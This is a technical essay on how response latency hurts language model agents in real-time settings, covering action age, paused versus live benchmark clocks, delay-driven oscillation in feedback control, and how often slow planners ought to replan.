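# Open-loop planning and closed-loop control for language model agents that think slowly

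## Background: acting on a world that does not wait

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as pressing a button or sending a robot across a room, and then reads a report of what happened. Choosing can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes, and in many settings the world keeps changing while the model chooses. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The agent controls Mario, who is running towards an enemy. It receives a description of the scene, and the model starts working out whether Mario should jump. Meanwhile, the game continues with the last command still in force, so Mario keeps running. Jumping may be the right choice, but the command is useless if it arrives after Mario has hit the enemy.

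The game in this test advances ten frames per second. GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, has a median response time of about 25 seconds, or 250 frames, in Mario. Jev, a faster model that scores a list of ready-made choices, takes about one second, or ten frames.

There are two delays to keep apart here. Response latency is the time from sending an observation to the model until its answer arrives. Action age is the time from the observation behind an action until that action takes effect. If t_o is the moment of observation, t_r the moment of response and t_a the moment when the game applies the action, then:

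- response latency = t_r − t_o
- action age = t_a − t_o

Latency and action age can be close in Mario, where a new frame comes every tenth of a second and an answer need not wait long for one. They differ more in Snake, where the snake moves one square about every 667 milliseconds and a turn can take effect only on a move. Pan and colleagues show a case in which the model saw the board at move 201 and chose to turn left, which was safe then. The answer took 824 milliseconds, and by then the snake had moved another square down. The left turn took effect on move 203 and ran the snake into a deadly decoy. The action was about 1.3 seconds old by then, the time from move 201 to move 203. Action age matters more than latency here because the outcome depends on the state of the world at t_a.

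When no decision has arrived in time, the system takes a default action. Mario's default is to continue the last command. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, set a default for each of their three test games. In Snake and Freeway, a road-crossing game, the character keeps moving in the same direction. In Overcooked, a two-player kitchen game, the cook stands idle. The designer has to choose a default, and there may be no harmless one. If the enemy is walking toward Mario, they will collide whether he keeps running or stands still.

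The same case shows the difference between open-loop planning and closed-loop control, two terms from control engineering. In this version of Mario, the model answers with a short schedule of button presses, such as run for five frames, hold jump for eight, then run again. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions that the system carries out without using new observations to change it. If the enemy turns round in the third frame, Mario still jumps in the sixth. Closed-loop control means observing repeatedly and using the new observations to choose actions, so that the system corrects errors and responds to changes. A person playing Mario does this by watching the enemy and pressing jump a little earlier or later as it moves. Most working systems combine the two by running a stretch of the plan open-loop, looking again and choosing the next stretch, and the length of the stretches matters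 a great deal.

### Sense-plan-act and Shakey

Robot builders faced these problems decades before language models existed. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes sense-plan-act, the design that dominated the field until the mid-1980s. A sensing system turns raw readings from cameras or sonar into a model of the world. A planner uses this model to generate a plan for reaching a given goal, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Gat compares executing such a plan to running a computer program. The intelligence went into composing the plan, and researchers found executing it easy and therefore uninteresting.

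Shakey, a wheeled robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, shows how the parts fit together. It had a television camera, a range finder, touch sensors and a radio link to a large computer that did its computation. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports. The model of the world was a list of statements in formal logic, 170 of them at the start of one experiment, including the robot's position, the room each box was in and which doorways were clear. The planning program, STRIPS, had a description of each action that listed what must be true beforehand, what stops being true afterwards and what becomes true. To go through a door, for example, Shakey must be next to it and the doorway must be clear; afterwards Shakey is in the adjoining room. STRIPS searched for a chain of actions that would turn the current model into one where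 the goal was true. Five actions were enough to block a certain doorway with a certain box: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

All this searching took place in the model, which described the world as it was when the sensors last took a reading. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, remember the robot "slowly and laboriously computing models of its environment". The delay did little harm because Shakey's rooms held boxes and wedges, which stay where they are until something pushes them. The researchers had also painted these objects in uniform colours and arranged the lighting to remove shadows, and the model listed the contents of every room but one as known. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, writes that following a plan without checking its effects is acceptable for a robot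 doing simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings such as these, but not for more intelligent agents in unconstrained ones.

Gat identifies two failures of the design. First, building the model and planning both take time, so the world may change in the meantime and the finished plan may no longer be valid. Second, a step may turn out differently from what the planner expected, and the later steps then happen in the wrong context. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome" because somebody has to chase the robot after a wrong turn to press the emergency stop.

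A schedule of button presses for Mario can fail in two ways. An enemy may move while the model is reasoning, so the schedule is out of date before it begins. Or the schedule may be good when it starts, but Mario catches the edge of a block and lands short, and the remaining presses make him run and jump from the wrong place. Gat attributes both failures to information stored inside the machine that no longer matches the world. A plan contains predictions, and even the counter that tracks the current step depends on the earlier steps having worked.

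The remedies differ, though. An executor that checks the world after each step can catch an unexpected outcome, and Shakey's builders saw the need for this early. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes their executor, PLANEX, which could repeat a failed step, skip one that had become unnecessary, or call for a new plan. So Shakey was never purely open-loop. In one experiment, the researchers put a box in front of a door on the robot's route. Shakey took a picture, found the way blocked and added the box to its model. PLANEX then found another version of the same plan that went through a different door.

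Checking between steps does not reduce planning time, and a robot that replans needs that time again. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, who worked on a later robot called Flakey, objected in *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains* (1987) that existing planners always took as long as they needed, however urgent the situation, and had no way of deciding to stop and act. They also objected that robots such as Shakey largely lost the ability to react to new situations while travelling, apart from low-level feedback and emergency mechanisms. *Robot System Architectures*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, attributes the problem to how the parts were arranged, with the planner holding up the controller and the controller having no direct access to sensor data. In 1986, Rodney Brooks proposed dropping plans and connecting sensors to motors through simple layers. Later designers ran fast and slow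 layers side by side.

### How a language model agent works

A language model agent also works in a cycle. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a description of the current situation. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model first tries possibilities and drops some of them, sometimes over thousands of tokens, and then gives its answer. The harness turns the answer into an action, observes the result, and sends the model a new description.

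The model generates tokens one after another, each depending on those before it, so the delay grows with the length of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues write the delay as T = N × TPOT, where N is the number of tokens and TPOT is the time per output token. On DeepSeek's online service in 2025, they measured about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, 500 tokens of reasoning take about 24 seconds, and 8,000 take more than six minutes. The time per token varies with the model and the hardware, but on any given system twice as much reasoning takes about twice as long. The designer therefore has to trade speed against decision quality, because longer reasoning is also the usual way to improve a model's decisions on hard problems.

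Most test environments do not penalize an agent for thinking slowly. Wen and colleagues compare two kinds of program loop. In the conventional loop, which has a paused clock, the environment moves on by one step only after the agent has observed, finished thinking and acted. In their real-time loop, which has a live clock, the agent has a fixed time to think. When the time is up, the environment moves on, using the agent's action if there is one and the default action if there is not. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), which tests agents that work from images, makes the same distinction. Stopping to reason is acceptable when the environment waits, but a video game or a physical device keeps changing, even during a single pass through the model.

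### Planning first or deciding step by step

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) sorts language model agents by how they use feedback. An open-loop agent reads the goal and the first observation, writes a whole plan and keeps to it. Other agents use each new observation to choose the next action but don't change any larger plan. The paper includes ReAct in this group, a method in which the model alternates between a little reasoning and a single action. The AdaPlanner system can also rewrite all the remaining steps of its plan. Its new plan P_t depends on the goal g, the record c_t of observations and actions so far, and the previous plan P_(t−1).

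In AdaPlanner's example, an agent in a simulated household has to put clean lettuce on the dining table. The first plan leaves out a trip to the sink, so the attempt to wash the lettuce fails. AdaPlanner then writes a revised plan that goes to the sink first, and resumes from the third step instead of starting again. This handles the unexpected outcome well, and PLANEX would have done something similar. But the household doesn't change while the model thinks, so the other failure, a change in the world during planning, never occurs.

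The choice between planning ahead and deciding one step at a time changes when the game keeps running while the model thinks. Suppose Mario needs twenty actions to get past a row of obstacles, and each call to the model takes 25 seconds. An agent that plans everything first waits 25 seconds once and then acts at the speed of the game. It never looks again, so later actions are based on older observations. For example, an action due four seconds into the plan is based on an observation 29 seconds old. An agent that decides one step at a time looks again before each call, so every action is based on an observation about 25 seconds old. But it has to call the model twenty times, which takes more than eight minutes, and for nearly all of that time Mario is running on an old command. Both agents act on observations at least as old as the latency of one call.

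The step-by-step agent is closed-loop in the ordinary sense, since it takes a fresh observation before every decision. But each model call takes 25 seconds, and until it ends the model works only from the description it received at the start. Wen and colleagues saw the consequence in Snake with an agent that reasons at length and then follows its plan. The snake moved forward while the model was still reasoning about an earlier state of the board, then followed the obsolete plan into a wall. Taking another observation after each action would not have prevented this, because the board changed while the model was reasoning.

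### What counts as slow

Whether any of these delays is too long depends on how fast the environment changes. Gat's rule is that the part of a robot that selects its next behaviour should not perform computations that take a long time relative to that rate of change. An answer that takes 25 seconds is too slow when Mario is a few steps from an enemy. In Temple, a running game that Pan and colleagues also use, one runner hits a barrier 0.48 seconds after the observation, so even a one-second answer comes too late. But Wen and colleagues ran some of their tests with a game that advanced once every six minutes, where a model that answered in 25 seconds would have had most of each step to spare.

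How long the model can think depends not only on the frame rate but also on how soon the situation changes enough to call for a different action. If the ground ahead of Mario is flat and empty for the next 300 frames, the right command is to keep running, and it will still be right when a slow answer arrives. Gat adds that the limit depends on the robot's repertoire of behaviours as well as on its environment, and the same holds for Mario. If the harness offered a command such as "run to the next obstacle and stop there", the same model would have longer to think, at least until an enemy reached Mario.

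## Measuring whether thinking is too slow for the task

To find out whether an agent thinks too slowly for a task, a designer needs to know how old the agent's observations are by the time it acts on them, how soon its answers go out of date, and how much its score drops when the environment keeps changing while it thinks.

The harness can supply the ages by recording when it took each observation, when the answer arrived and when the action took effect. Latency alone can mislead where the world accepts actions only at certain moments, as in the Snake game that Pan and colleagues use. An answer to an observation made at one move takes effect at the next if it arrives within the 667 milliseconds between moves, and a whole move later if it does not. For a response latency L and a time T between moves:

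- action age = T × (L/T, rounded up to a whole number)

The left turn that killed the snake came from an answer that took 824 milliseconds. That rounds up to two 667-millisecond intervals, so the action age was 1,334 milliseconds. An answer 160 milliseconds faster would have fit in one interval and halved the age. Cutting an answer from 600 milliseconds to 100 would not have reduced the age, because both times fit in one interval.

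The log should keep the full distribution of latencies, because an average hides the slow answers. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its maker promotes for fast responses, had a median latency of 0.88 seconds in Mario, but one answer in twenty took 13.6 seconds or more. A model that Alibaba Cloud serves had a median of 0.53 seconds in Snake, which is less than the time for one move, but its 95th percentile was 6.5 seconds, or nearly ten moves. An agent that makes a hundred decisions in a game will get about five answers that slow, and in Snake a single one can be enough to lose the game.

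A designer can estimate how long an action stays safe as the situation changes by recording some play and checking whether the action chosen for each sampled observation would still be legal and safe one second later, five seconds later, and so on. The delay at which one action in twenty fails this check is a reasonable first limit on the time between observing and acting.

Where safety is hard to define, the designer can show the same model the state at the later moment and count how often its choice differs. Models do not always answer the same question the same way, so this count needs a baseline from asking twice about the same state. Some harnesses already check part of this. When an answer arrives in Pan and colleagues' Tetris, the harness tests whether the falling piece can still reach the chosen spot, and it can query the model again if not. The designer can count those failures without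 adding another test.

These measurements suggest that delay is a problem but do not show how much it lowers the agent's score. To measure that, the designer runs the same agent on the same tasks, first with a paused clock and then with a live one. The model, instructions, random seeds, legal actions and length of the game stay fixed. The paused score minus the live score is the loss due to delay.

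### The same games on a paused and a live clock

Pan and colleagues ran this comparison with RealtimeBench, their set of 180 tasks in six types of game. The games are Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple, River, in which the player steers a plane and shoots, and Bird, in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. The models read text descriptions and choose from legal actions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. The results below come from ten test tasks per game, with GPT-6.1-sol at medium reasoning effort.

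| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response on average across the six games, and it outplays Jev in five of them when the game waits for each response. When the game runs in real time, GPT-6.1-sol loses 42 points and Jev loses 15, which puts Jev ahead. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's score is equivalent to roughly 36 pieces of food per game when the game waits, but only one piece in ten games when it doesn't.

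Pan and colleagues also ran the games at one and a half times and twice the normal speed. GPT-6.1-sol's scores were already so low that they could barely fall further. Jev's average score fell to 10.9 and then 6.6. It lost little in Mario, but its Snake score fell from 14.98 to 2.47 at one and a half times speed, where a move lasts 444 milliseconds. Jev's median latency in Snake was 330 milliseconds and its 95th percentile was 440, so about one answer in twenty would miss its move at that speed, and about half would at double speed. These late answers may explain the drop in Snake, though nobody tested this. Designers can speed up a task in the same way to learn how much extra delay an agent can tolerate from a busy server or a slower network before its performance drops.

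The scores of all thirteen models on the live clock show that picking the fastest model available would be a mistake, despite Jev's advantage. These scores were measured before any use of TORSI, the training method that Pan and colleagues later propose.

| Model | Average live score | Mean latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | 16.62 | 0.82 |
| Clef 27B | 16.34 | 0.65 |
| Jev | 13.51 | 0.52 |
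| StartLux 4B | 12.22 | 0.28 |
| Clef-flash 9B | 7.66 | 0.31 |
| JevK5 4B | 7.42 | 0.25 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 5.95 | 1.60 |
| GLiClass | 4.42 | 0.40 |
| mini-Jev | 4.01 | 0.47 |
| decision-model-preview | 3.80 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 2.44 | 7.72 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 1.65 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.51 | 18.97 |

Open-Jev-2B answers in 0.41 seconds and scores about as poorly as GPT-6.1-sol. The two best models are among the slower of those that answer within a second. No model averages more than 16.62, so even the best perform poorly despite answering quickly.

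Models that work from images show the same gap. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, a set of 100 small games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 9% live and 75% with the clock paused. Slowing the games down 64 times, so that a ten-second response took about 0.16 seconds of game time, raised the pass rate to only 57%. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting added eight percentage points when the games waited for the player, but only one point when they ran live.

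A slow model can still outperform faster competitors in real time if the tasks suit it. In *Realtime-Bench*, which is a different test from RealtimeBench, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. In real time, GPT-6 Astra solved 36% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, while Jev, which answered in under a second, solved 8%. People who tried the same tasks acted about every 0.87 seconds, compared with 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the agents. They won 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent, but finished only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Tang and colleagues attribute people's low score on the web tasks to the instructions and unfamiliar rules, which people took longer to work through.

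They also used a clock that advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens the model generates, regardless of server speed. Wen and colleagues had used a similar clock. The token clock helps a designer see where the delay comes from. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the live one. Most of the drop from 70% to 14% would therefore remain on a service that generated 64 tokens per second with no other overhead. Recovering that part would require shorter reasoning or faster generation.

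*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) studied small, fast models trained to imitate a slower decision-maker, in a game and a simulated conveyor belt. Such a model loses performance both by acting late and by choosing worse actions. On one of the machines tested, the two losses were similar in size. Pausing the clock removes only the loss from lateness, so a paused test can rank a slow, careful agent above a fast one that would do better in use, even when its scores are correct. The recommendation is to report both losses, measured on the machine and schedule that the agent will have in use.

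### Adding delay on purpose

Comparing GPT-6.1-sol with Jev changes both the model and the delay. A cleaner test keeps the model the same and varies only the delay. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this with twelve new games that models play from images. In the ordinary test, the game pauses while the model responds, and the action takes effect at once. In the delayed test, the game also pauses, but before applying the action, the harness runs the game for as long as the model spent computing. This delay includes the model's computing time but not network delays. Only four models had timings reliable enough to use.

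What the delay did depended on the game:

- In MonsterShoot, where targets move, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.464 to 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- In SoloCraft, where the player fetches and delivers items before a deadline, it fell from 0.252 to 0.052.
- In LastStand, where floor tiles drop away and the best policy is mostly to stand still, two of the four models scored higher with the delay. There were only five games per model, and scores varied between games by about as much as they rose.

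SoloCraft and MonsterShoot need different remedies. In SoloCraft, GPT-5.5 completed 43 actions per game without the delay and 8 with it, while its score per action stayed at about 0.006. Each action was as useful as before, so returning several actions in each answer would help. In MonsterShoot, shots went wide or came late, and an agent that fired more shots based on the same outdated observation would keep missing. Logging score per action alongside the total score is easy and helps distinguish these cases.

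*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player shooting game. On its live clock, the game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and the default action is to do nothing. All the models ran with extended thinking switched off, but Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro still took a median of 3.2 seconds per answer. When four copies of it had to collect coins together, their score fell from 0.78 with a paused clock to 0.13 at 250 milliseconds and 0.04 at 40 milliseconds. In the single-player version, it scored 0.93 with a paused clock and 0.16 at 40 milliseconds, while a simple rule-based bot scored 0.37 on both clocks.

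The most useful test ran Qwen 3.5 27B on a local machine and added fixed delays to its answers. The game advanced every 250 milliseconds.

| Added delay (milliseconds) | Average score | Steps with a new action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 74% |
| 250 | 0.29 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 8% |

Since nothing else changed, the delay caused the fall in scores, and it did so in two ways. Each action was older when it took effect, and the character stood still more often because that is the default action. At the longest delay, it was motionless for 92% of the steps. A default of continuing the last movement might have given quite different scores, so a designer who copies this test should use the default action that the finished system will use.

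### When both players are slow

Delay that greatly lowers scores in a solo game may hardly change who wins a match between two players. If both respond equally late, neither gets extra moves, and each acts on equally old information about the other. Suppose the stronger player gains an average of μ points on the opponent per move, with standard deviation σ, and moves are independent. After n moves, the lead has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so the ratio of the two is (μ/σ)√n. Delay reduces n and therefore this ratio, so the stronger player is still the favourite but has a smaller expected lead and loses more often.

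Lin and colleagues saw roughly this in MidlineClash, a two-player race to fill orders. The delay cut the moves per player from about 42 to about 18, which, by the formula above, shrinks the lead relative to luck by about a third. Without the delay, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten games. With it, GPT-5.5 won five, lost three and drew two, with low scores such as 1–0 and 2–2. Lin and colleagues say that both players face the same delay, but their own timings contradict this, since GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds per decision and the other models needed 4 to 7. The match suggests at most that a better player can stay ahead while moving less often, and ten games are weak evidence for that.

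Match scores also depend on the opponents. In ROAR's last-survivor contest, the score of a policy that picks actions at random rose from 0.09 on the paused clock to 0.12 at 40 milliseconds because the stronger models around it played worse. Similarly, an agent tested only against copies of itself could seem to play well on a live clock and then lose badly to a faster opponent. Opponents with a fixed speed, such as the scripted bots that Wang and colleagues used in their added-delay test, avoid this problem.

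### How much accuracy to give up for speed

If the tests show that an agent is too slow, the obvious remedy is to use a smaller or more heavily compressed model. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compressed the models by storing their numbers in fewer bits, which makes them faster but, past some point, worse.

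Their first task simulates share trading. When a gap opens between buying and selling prices, the simulated exchange gives better prices to agents that respond sooner. The 14-billion model earned 17.2% in a day when it took 1.30 seconds per decision, 23.1% at 0.80 seconds and 26.5% at 0.71. Compressing it further cut the time to 0.62 seconds but halved the gain to 12.9%, and at 0.56 seconds it earned nothing. The 7-billion model answered in under 0.4 seconds and lost money. The useful finding is that the yield peaked at an intermediate response time. The yields themselves are weak evidence about real markets, since the data cover two companies' shares on one day and the researchers wrote the penalty for slowness into the simulator.

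In the fighting game Street Fighter, performance peaks at a different point. The 3-billion-parameter model did best, at 195 milliseconds per decision, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model took only 142 milliseconds but ranked well below it. Kang and colleagues note that answering in under about 200 milliseconds brings no benefit, because each action takes about that long to play out. As in Snake, once an answer arrives within the current step, any remaining time is better spent on choosing well.

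### What delay does to feedback

In the examples so far, acting late has meant a missed shot or a collision. When an agent continually corrects an error, such as a robot's drift from the centre line of a corridor, delay can also cause the corrections themselves to increase the error.

Let x be the robot's distance from the line in metres. The agent steers back at a speed proportional to the distance it sees, k metres per second for each metre. The correction time, 1/k, is how long that speed would need to remove the whole error. Without delay, dx/dt = −kx, and the error shrinks smoothly for any k. With a delay of d seconds the steering depends on where the robot was d seconds ago:

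- dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

Suppose for now that the agent senses continuously, so that its commands form a steady stream, each d seconds late. At the border between shrinking and growing errors, the error swings with constant size, x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωd), which holds at all times if ωd = π/2 and ω = k. The swings therefore die out if kd is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow if it is above. At the border, each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late, so the robot steers hardest just as it crosses the line.

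A language model agent senses less often than that. It looks once, thinks for d seconds, and its answer stays in force until the next one arrives. Number the looks n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, d seconds apart. The answer to look n takes effect at look n+1 and lasts until look n+2, and in that time it moves the robot by kd x(n):

- x(n+2) = x(n+1) − kd x(n)

Trying x(n) = zⁿ gives z² − z + kd = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4kd))/2. If kd is at most 1/4, both values of z are real and lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without swinging. If kd is larger, z is complex and the robot swings from side to side. The swings change in size by a factor of √(kd) per look, so they die out only if kd is below 1. This limit of 1 is lower than 1.57 because the command in force is now between d and 2d seconds old.

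Here is the robot's position in metres for d = 19 seconds, GPT-6.1-sol's mean latency, when it starts one metre off the line:

| Correction time | 0 s | 19 s | 38 s | 57 s | 76 s | 95 s | 114 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 s (kd = 1/4) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 19 s (kd = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12.7 s (kd = 1.5) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 |

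In the middle row, the agent's first answer brings the robot exactly to the line after 38 seconds. But the agent had looked again at 19 seconds, when the robot was still a metre off, so its second answer then carries the robot a metre too far. At this latency, the correction time must exceed 19 seconds for the swings to die out and be at least 76 seconds for the robot to return smoothly. For Jev, whose latency is 0.52 seconds, these limits are about half a second and two seconds.

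The derivation assumes a single error, a command proportional to the last error seen, a robot that responds at once, no outside forces, and a constant delay. Real delays vary: in Mario, one in twenty of GPT-6.1-sol's answers took 79 seconds or more, and a correction time based on the mean doesn't allow for them. An error that grows by itself, like the tilt of a falling pole, must be corrected with even less delay. However, the agent in the derivation ignores the commands it has already sent, and one that accounted for them could correct errors faster. The limits also don't apply to an enemy walking towards Mario, which sets a deadline instead of creating an error that can be corrected gradually.

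### From games to deployments

Most of this evidence comes from games, many of them chosen or built because they are sensitive to delay. To test how far their result carries over, Wang and colleagues ran Gemini-3.1 Pro in two other simulated worlds for four agents. When the clock advanced in 40-millisecond steps instead of pausing, the model's success rate fell from 0.70 to 0.05 in ROAR and from 0.45 to 0.40 in a building task, and stayed at 0.55 in a cooking task. The model was the same in all three, but delay matters less in some tasks than in others. In cooking, for example, a pot is usually still where it was when an agent returns three seconds late.

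*LongBusBench* (2026) tests a simulated task that is closer to ordinary work. Agents control buses by choosing a program that runs until they replace it, and a new choice can take effect every 300 seconds. Median delays were 48 to 55 seconds, far longer than GPT-6.1-sol's in Mario, but only 2.1 to 2.6% of calls took longer than 300 seconds. Letting the simulation run during those calls left the ranking of the five controllers unchanged. With the best controller, the average wait rose from 424.9 to 437.9 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Instant answers would therefore have shortened the average wait by an estimated 13 seconds, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about 29 seconds.

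## Choosing how often to replan

The bus controllers could work with slow answers because each decision stayed in force for at least five minutes. A designer who cannot make a model answer faster can often get a similar effect by querying it less often and having the agent carry out more of each plan between queries. The agent then spends more of its time acting, but its later actions rest on older observations. Control engineers have long faced this choice, and they usually plan far ahead, carry out only the start of the plan, and then observe and plan again.

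### Planning far ahead and carrying out a little

Engineers call this method model predictive control. IEEE's introductory page *Predictive Control* describes a controller that uses a mathematical model to forecast a system's behavior and find the best sequence of actions over a limited period. The controller applies only the first action, then moves the period forward one step and solves the problem again with updated information. Because the end of the plan moves forward with each step, engineers call this a receding horizon.

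A textbook chapter, *Model Predictive Control*, sets out the calculation. Suppose the controller adjusts a heater's power u to bring a tank of water to temperature s. At step k it chooses M settings, u(k) to u(k+M−1), and holds the last one constant after that. For any such sequence, the model predicts the next P temperatures, ŷ(k+1) to ŷ(k+P). A simple controller picks the sequence with the smallest total squared error:

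- J = [ŷ(k+1) − s]² + [ŷ(k+2) − s]² + … + [ŷ(k+P) − s]²

It applies u(k), measures the actual temperature, and starts again at step k+1.

Computing a long plan can be worthwhile even if the agent discards most of it, because the first action often makes sense only in view of later ones. For example, Mario has to start running well before the edge to clear a wide gap. The benefit of running appears only if the plan extends to the far side of the gap, rather than covering just the next few frames.

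A designer therefore has two lengths to choose. The planning horizon is how far ahead the plan reaches, and the control horizon is how much of the plan the agent carries out before making a new one. The textbook chapter instead uses "control horizon" for the number of moves M that the controller computes. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the number of actions the robot carries out between plans, which is more useful when planning is slow. The paper does not vary the planning horizon because language models typically write a plan for the whole remaining task each time.

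A small example shows the benefit of a short control horizon. A robot has to roll 10 metres in five one-second steps, but its wheels slip, so each step covers only 90% of the commanded distance. The planner doesn't account for the slip. If it plans once, it commands five 2-metre steps and the robot stops a metre short. If it replans along the way, each new plan divides the remaining distance among the remaining steps.

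| Steps between plans | Plans made | Distance short at the end | Total time if a plan takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 m | 25 s |
| 3 | 2 | 0.46 m | 45 s |
| 1 | 5 | 0.24 m | 105 s |

A second plan removes more than half of the error, and three more plans remove less than half of what remains. When planning is fast, the robot might as well make all five. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 19 milliseconds per plan for a simulated robot that acts every 100 milliseconds, so five plans take less than a tenth of a second. With a language model that thinks for 20 seconds per plan, making five plans instead of one lengthens the job from 25 seconds to nearly two minutes.

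### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built to test agents in changing surroundings. Holes appear at random places on the grid and later vanish, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Kinny and Georgeff controlled how long planning took, how fast the world changed, and how many steps the agent took before replanning. They called an agent bold if it always finished its plan and cautious if it replanned after every step. They measured effectiveness, which is the agent's score as a share of the highest score it could have achieved.

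When planning was slow, the bold agent did better, because planning at every step uses up time, as it did for Mario. If a hole is ten steps away and planning takes as long as moving four steps, the bold agent arrives in the time it takes to move 14 steps. The cautious agent takes as long as 50 steps, and the hole may well have disappeared by then. If planning takes only a tenth as long as a step, the two arrive after 10.1 and 11 steps' time, so the cautious agent loses little time by checking.

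The gap between them closed as planning took less time and the world changed faster. In a fast-changing world, the bold agent often walks all the way to a hole that vanished soon after it set out. Kinny and Georgeff therefore also compared ways of reacting to change, and a bold agent that replanned as soon as its target vanished did best at every rate of change in the comparison they show. This agent spends time on a new plan only when the old one has become useless. It can still walk past a better hole that opened on the way, but in these tests it lost less by missing such holes than it would have lost by replanning constantly.

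Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* later repeated the study in a larger Tileworld that gave the agent more to think about. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and a hole filled with matching tiles earned more points. The agent also had to go back for fuel, which it burned faster when it carried more tiles. Commitment worked a little differently too, in that the agent ignored new options that conflicted with its current plans unless they looked important enough to trigger an override. Pollack compared 14 strengths of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

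The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, with the largest advantage at moderate rates. At the slowest rate, the difference was 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The difference rose to 7.0 standard errors at a rate of 20 on Pollack's scale and fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60. In a slow world, few new options turn up and there is time to consider them all, so ignoring them saves little. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything they tried. Beyond a certain level, stronger commitment brought no further gain.

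### An illustrative rule for the interval

The tradeoff between thinking time and outdated plans is simple enough to write as a formula. The derivation below is an illustration that neither Kinny and Georgeff nor Pollack tested.

Suppose an agent observes the world, stands idle for p seconds while the model thinks, acts on the plan for T seconds, and then observes again. Changes that ruin the plan come at random, r per second on average, and after such a change the rest of the plan is useless. The chance that a plan is still good t seconds after the observation is exp(−rt). The expected useful time in one cycle is the sum of these chances over the time spent acting:

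- useful time = ∫ exp(−r(p + t)) dt, for t from 0 to T, = exp(−rp) (1 − exp(−rT)) / r

The whole cycle lasts T + p seconds, so the useful share of the agent's time is:

- U = exp(−rp) (1 − exp(−rT)) / (r(T + p))

If T is short, the agent spends most of its time thinking. If T is long, it spends most of its time on a ruined plan. Setting the derivative of U with respect to T to zero gives the best interval:

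- exp(rT) = 1 + r(T + p)

When rp is small, rT is small too, and exp(rT) is close to 1 + rT + (rT)²/2. Most of the terms then cancel:

- T ≈ √(2p/r)

A planner that takes four times as long to plan should therefore act for about twice as long between plans. If the world changes four times as fast, the planner should replan after about half as long.

A designer can estimate r from the replay check described earlier, which finds the delay d at which one action in twenty is no longer safe. Setting exp(−rd) to 0.95 gives r = 0.051/d. Plan-ruining changes occur about once every 600 seconds if d is 30 seconds, and about once every 20 seconds if d is one second. The table gives the useful share in both cases for a model that thinks for 20 seconds.

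| Seconds acting between plans (T) | One change per 600 s | One change per 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 23 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 149 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 600 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

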